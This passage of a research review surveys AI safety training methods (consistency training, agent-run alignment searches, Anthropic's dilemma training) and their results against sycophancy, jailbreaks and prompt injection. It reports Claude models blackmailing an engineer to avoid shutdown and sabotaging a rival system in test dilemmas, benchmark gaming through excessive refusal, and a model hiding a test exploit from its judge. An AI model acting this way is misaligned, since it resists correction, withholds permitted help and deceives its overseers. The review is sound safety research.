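where the weights w and the constant b are the same for every answer. It can succeed only if one fixed combination of features separates the two groups. With GPT-4o's answers as the chosen ones, it gave nearly all of them a score close to 1 and nearly all the rejected answers a score close to 0. With the model's own answers on both sides, the scores overlapped.

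A plot of the classifier's loss against attack success for the different models and datasets showed that attack success was lowest when the answers were moderately hard to tell apart. Very easy pairs probably let the model rely on surface cues. In very hard pairs, the two answers may have been about equally safe, or the labels may have been inconsistent.

No single cue seems to be responsible for the attack success rate. In a follow-up on the pairs that contrast the dataset's preferred answers with the model's own, the rate was 51%. It was 49% after the researchers matched the average lengths of the two sets of answers, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% when they kept only pairs whose answers were equally relevant to the prompt. With 100 test prompts, the standard error of such a difference is about seven points, so none of these changes clearly had an effect.

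The plot shows a correlation, and the researchers didn't vary separability on its own. Easy separation also isn't always a fault. A refusal and bomb-making instructions are easy to tell apart, and the model should learn that difference. A developer could check what the classifier has learned by running it on answers to harmless requests from the same two writers. If it can still tell the two writers' answers apart, it is detecting the writer rather than the safety of the answer.

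The same check would suit corrected pairs. If a stronger model wrote the corrections, the check could show whether they carry that model's style, which is the problem Yamamoto and Kawahara found in mixed-source pairs.

### Fresh and frozen self-supervision

*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) compares fresh and frozen training signals when both come from the model itself. The method uses no preference pairs. It starts with a clean prompt x, on which the model behaves well, and an altered version x̃, on which it may not. For example, x̃ might add a user's wrong suggestion to a question.

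A frozen copy of the starting model acts as the teacher and sees only the clean prompt. In the older, frozen form of consistency training, the teacher answers every clean prompt before training begins, and the student learns by supervised training to give the same answers to the altered prompts. In on-policy consistency training (OPCT), the student answers the altered prompt itself at every step. The teacher then calculates how likely each token of that answer would be in reply to the clean prompt. The training signal for token t is

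$$\delta_t=\log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde{x})-\log \pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where π_θ is the student and π_T the teacher. Training lowers the probability of tokens with a positive δ and raises that of tokens with a negative one. Averaged over the student's answers, the sum of these terms is the KL divergence from the teacher's distribution to the student's.

Suppose that after a user's objection the student assigns probability 0.6 to "poet" and 0.4 to "musician", while the teacher, whose prompt omits the objection, assigns them 0.02 and 0.98. The signal is +3.4 for "poet" and −0.9 for "musician". The method doesn't need a verifier to check Canty's occupation, but it does need a clean prompt on which the model already behaves well, so it can't teach the model new facts.

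The altered prompts for sycophancy were multiple-choice questions in which the user promoted a wrong option. The table gives percentages averaged over Qwen3-8B, Nemotron-30B and gpt-oss-20b.

| | Untrained | Frozen answers | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the user's wrong option | 15.4 | 11.2 | 8.1 |
| Increase due to the user's suggestion | 9.7 | 5.5 | 2.4 |

The second row subtracts the rate at which the model picked the same wrong option without a suggestion, which was 5.7% in all three columns. Most of the 8.1% that remained after training is therefore ordinary error. OPCT removed about three-quarters of the suggestion's effect, and training on frozen answers removed a little over two-fifths.

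One test question, about what raises the risk of lung cancer, included the claim that a leading expert had chosen saturated fat. After training on frozen answers, Qwen3-8B cited a trial that pointed to high-dose beta-carotene supplements and identified them as the right option, but still chose saturated fat because the expert had chosen it. After OPCT, it chose the beta-carotene supplements.

The test questions were new and the suggestions came in 60 different wordings, so this is good evidence of transfer to new prompts. It provides little evidence about new formats, since every test was a multiple-choice question with a suggestion in the same message. Every suggestion was also wrong, in training and in the test, so a model that had learned to ignore all suggestions would do perfectly, even though it would also ignore a user with good evidence.

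### Attacks that adapt

For jailbreaks, the clean prompt was a plain harmful request, which the model usually refused, and the altered prompt put the same request in a role-play or fictional scenario. Training used 100 such requests. On another 100 requests disguised in the same kind of way, attacks succeeded 32% to 38% of the time against the models before training, 0% to 4% after training on frozen answers, and 0% to 1% after OPCT. The two methods performed about equally well on this test.

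Han and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against each defended model separately. The attacking model had up to 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests and could adjust each attempt based on the earlier replies. The table shows the percentage of requests on which it eventually succeeded.

| Model | Untrained | Frozen answers | OPCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
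| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's figures for the frozen answers average 9.6%, but its text gives an average of 5%. OPCT does better on both Qwen models whichever average is correct.

A third experiment tested whether a model mentions a danger that the user has overlooked. In one prompt, a user asks for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, who could choke on them. During training, only the teacher's prompt included the relevant safety fact. Training covered medicines, older people, chemicals and cybersecurity, while the test covered animals, children and the outdoors. To do well, the model had to bring up facts that had never appeared in its training prompts.

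For a threshold τ, let S(τ) be the share of safety facts on which the model passes at least a fraction τ of the prompts. The score is the average of S(τ) over nine thresholds, six of which are 0.84 or higher, so a model must pass consistently to score well. OPCT scored higher than training on frozen answers for two of three models and about the same for the third. This shows transfer to new subject areas, but the behaviour was still warning people about hazards. OPCT also led to some overcorrection. On harmless questions about similar topics, where a bare refusal counts as a failure, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 0.89 to 0.81 after OPCT.

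### What safety training cost in ability

Models trained with OPCT lost less general ability than models trained on frozen answers, but their losses were not always small. The next table shows accuracy on GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science questions), MATH-500 and IFEval after jailbreak training.

| Model | Training | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 40.9 | 89.2 | 84.3 |
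| | Frozen answers | 39.4 | 87.6 | 45.3 |
| | OPCT | 43.4 | 88.6 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 57.1 | 80.8 | 84.1 |
| | Frozen answers | 16.7 | 57.4 | 76.9 |
| | OPCT | 37.9 | 59.2 | 76.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | None | 62.6 | 90.6 | 74.1 |
| | Frozen answers | 3.5 | 6.8 | 10.2 |
| | OPCT | 57.6 | 88.4 | 62.1 |

After training on frozen answers, gpt-oss-20b solved only 7% of MATH-500, so its perfect record against the adaptive attacker is almost meaningless. The model may be unable to give useful help with anything, harmful or not. OPCT lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by about 19 points on GPQA-Diamond and 22 on MATH-500, which is too much to call "minimal" degradation, as the paper's title does. The training prompts were all harmful requests, so mixing in ordinary ones might have reduced the damage. After sycophancy training, which used ordinary questions as prompts, gpt-oss-20b stayed within about seven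 points of its original scores with OPCT but lost 15 to 35 points with training on frozen answers.

The two methods differed in more than the freshness of their answers. OPCT also scored individual tokens, used the student's answers instead of the teacher's, and involved more training. In jailbreak training on Qwen3-4B, it made 18 passes over the prompts with eight answers to each, compared with five passes and one stored answer. A cleaner test of freshness would be to save the student's early answers and keep applying the same token-level loss to them. OPCT was also slower, taking about 16 hours for a sycophancy run, compared with roughly 25 minutes for training on stored answers. Han and colleagues didn't compare either method with DPO.

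### Data source and training objective

A much larger search gives some evidence on whether the data or the loss matters more. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to reduce ten alignment failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and power seeking. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained an open model of 2 to 7 billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one GPU, saw the model's scores and tried again. Five agents worked on each failure and shared their results.

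Each failure had three to five benchmarks. If the untrained model scores s₀ on benchmark b and the trained model scores s, the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved is

$$c_b=\frac{s-s_0}{1-s_0}.$$

The overall score is the geometric mean of these shares, so it depends heavily on the smallest one. A method that closes 60%, 30% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 12%, whereas their ordinary average is 30%. If a method closes none of the gap on even one benchmark, its score is zero.

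The agents proposed 1,601 methods, of which 74% used text from the model being trained. The main form of training was supervised fine-tuning in 56% of the methods, preference optimisation in 28% and self-distillation in 14%. For power seeking, 95% of the methods used preference optimisation, mostly DPO. For sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. These percentages measure what the agents tried, not what worked. The rules pushed the agents towards the model's own text by banning text from larger models, and the agents tended to follow the existing literature. The agents working on jailbreaks and on concealed uncertainty provided more useful evidence, because they began with supervised training and switched to preference optimisation when it scored better.

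One sycophancy method that Chen and colleagues give as an example closely resembles the Canty pair. The model answers a question, and a template adds an objection. The same model then writes two replies under different instructions, one that stands by the answer and one that gives in, and DPO uses the first as the preferred reply. The model wrote both replies, but it gave in because it was instructed to, so the rejected reply is an inserted error rather than a natural one.

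Chen and colleagues repeated the sycophancy search on Qwen3.5-2B with some options removed, to compare the effects of data and objectives. The table shows the best result of each search as the percentage of the gap closed. The feedback benchmark tests whether the model's comments on a piece of work depend on what the user thinks of it. The other benchmark uses posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly.

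| What the agents could use | Overall score | Feedback | Personal conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training, public data only | 6.0 | 41.0 | 1.5 |
| Supervised training, any permitted data | 4.5 | 37.0 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus self-distillation | 18.7 | 61.9 | 12.9 |
| Any method | 26.4 | 67.7 | 33.3 |

Access to the model's own text didn't help when the agents could use only supervised training. The difference between 4.5% and 6.0% could be chance, since each row comes from a single search. Adding a self-distillation loss improved results a lot, with the same freedom over data. The unrestricted agents did better still, mostly by improving the teacher. They altered the teacher's internal activations to make it less sycophantic, then trained the model to match the teacher.

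This fits OPCT's results and PACE's, where supervised training on corrections did much worse than preference training. A model's own text may help only when the loss is suited to it. But the geometric mean exaggerates the difference. On the feedback benchmark alone, supervised training closed more than half as much of the gap as the unrestricted methods did. No search was restricted to preference optimisation, so the experiment can't rank DPO against self-distillation. Chen and colleagues compared these methods only on the benchmarks the agents were optimising, for one failure in one small model.

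Another of their experiments shows that changing only the training data can achieve a lot. In their best attempt, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 examples to raise an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The agents chose that attempt by its score on the same audit, so some of the improvement may not carry over to other tests. Even so, the experiment is a reason not to apply the sycophancy result to every model and failure.

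### Why one benchmark is not enough

How far an improvement transfers seems to depend on how many different tests guide the training. In another variation, one team of agents optimised for a single benchmark of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model is processing. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed −11.9% and 2.0%, so the model got worse on one and hardly changed on the other. The model had learned something specific to the first benchmark's attacks rather than a general habit of ignoring hidden instructions.

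Chen and colleagues repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams, each optimising a different benchmark. The typical agent's best method closed between 24% and 79% of the gap on its own benchmark. On the measures the team hadn't seen, the average change was close to zero for all three winners.

Refusing more was often the easiest way to score well. On one of the three benchmarks, methods that failed a check for excessive refusal closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for those that passed. The worst of the models that failed answered only 6% of harmless requests. Corrections of harmful answers could also teach a model to refuse too much, because each one replaces an answer with a refusal. To prevent this, a developer would have to include harmless requests that the model should answer, much as the trivia pairs described earlier include users who are right.

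When the agents optimised several benchmarks at once, their improvements carried over better. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Some of these benchmarks tested only new prompts, such as unseen games from the same collection of text adventures. The prompt injection benchmark also changed the format by requiring the model to use tools as an agent. The best methods usually also helped in improvised conversations with an auditing model and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

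These results suggest transfer within one type of failure, but they don't show that training against sycophancy, for example, also reduces deception. The best method on the benchmarks did little or no better in the audits than one from the middle of the ranking. For prompt injection, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 8.7, the mid-ranked method 2.5 and the best method 2.1. For deception, the scores were 7.5, 5.4 and 5.7 respectively.

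The agents' best method for deception also addressed overcorrection, which OPCT's sycophancy test couldn't detect. The method gave the model pairs of passages that were identical except that one contained a false statement to correct and the other a true statement to accept, so the model couldn't succeed by contradicting everything.

This study's capability checks were fairly weak and would usually miss a drop of less than 11 to 13 points. Instruction following got worse in all ten main experiments, by up to 12 points.

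### Reasons, revisions and new situations

Training on cases that closely resemble a test can be misleading, because it improves the score without fixing the underlying problem. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic. In fictional dilemmas, Claude models acting as agents sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged a competing system. The researchers generated many similar dilemmas, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well, and used them for supervised training of Claude Sonnet 4. The model's rate of misbehaviour on the test dilemmas fell only from 22% to 15%.

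The researchers then had the model write its training answers under extra instructions, for instance to be open about its uncertainty and respect established rules, and removed the instructions before training. In the new answers, the model took the same kind of action but was more likely to discuss the ethical reasons for it. With the best instructions, misbehaviour fell to about 3%, and training on a larger set of such answers reduced it to about 1%.

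Training on dilemmas like those in the tests didn't reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never used blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes the remaining misalignment harder to detect.

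A different dataset, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, transferred much better. It reduced misbehaviour on the test to the same level as the larger set of dilemmas did, with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model did best overall on the audit. The improvement carried over to a new format as well as new prompts, because the model was trained on ordinary conversations and tested while in charge of tools. This result also came closer than the others to showing transfer to new behaviour, since the model learned to advise someone else and then acted better itself.

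The last step in making this dataset resembles the correction step in the full loop. The model reviewed each finished conversation alongside the relevant part of Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and rewrote the assistant's answer to follow it more closely. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour on the test was 19% instead of about 1%, even though the first drafts had also been written to follow the constitution.

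The training used only the rewritten answers, and many of the drafts were probably acceptable, so the results don't show what would happen if a developer ran DPO on each draft paired with its revision. They do suggest that a correction should explain why the better action is better. In the Canty example, a reply that gives the grounds for "musician" and describes what evidence would change the answer may teach the model more than one that only repeats the word.

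### Surviving later training

Developers usually keep training a model after its first round of safety training, so any improvement has to survive the later training. Kutasov and colleagues prepared several versions of a small Claude model. One had only general supervised training. The others had first trained on documents about the constitution, and some then also trained on better safety examples. All the versions then went through the same reinforcement learning, and those that were better aligned at the start remained so throughout.

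That is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning was also aimed at harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction. A harder test would be to train the model on tasks whose scoring it can exploit, such as programming problems with weak tests. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would prevent reward hacking in that case, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements last through extensive training on other tasks. If a fault survives the corrections, later training on the model's own output could strengthen it again, as Africa and Mani found with sycophancy.

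### Training a failure out of sight

All these measurements depend on detecting the failure, and training on corrected pairs could teach a model to hide it. Suppose a model passes a programming test by exploiting a flaw in it, and describes the exploit in its reasoning. A judging model uses that description to mark the answer as a failure. If the corrector removes the description but leaves the exploit, the second check may approve the result, and DPO will then train the model to exploit the flaw without mentioning it. The next round will collect fewer failures, which the developer may mistake for progress.

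To avoid this, the verifier should check what the model did, here the program itself, using tests the model can't see. A correction then passes only if it removes the exploit. The developer can still read the reasoning to find failures, but should leave it out of the text the loss compares, so that training doesn't reward the model for hiding failures.
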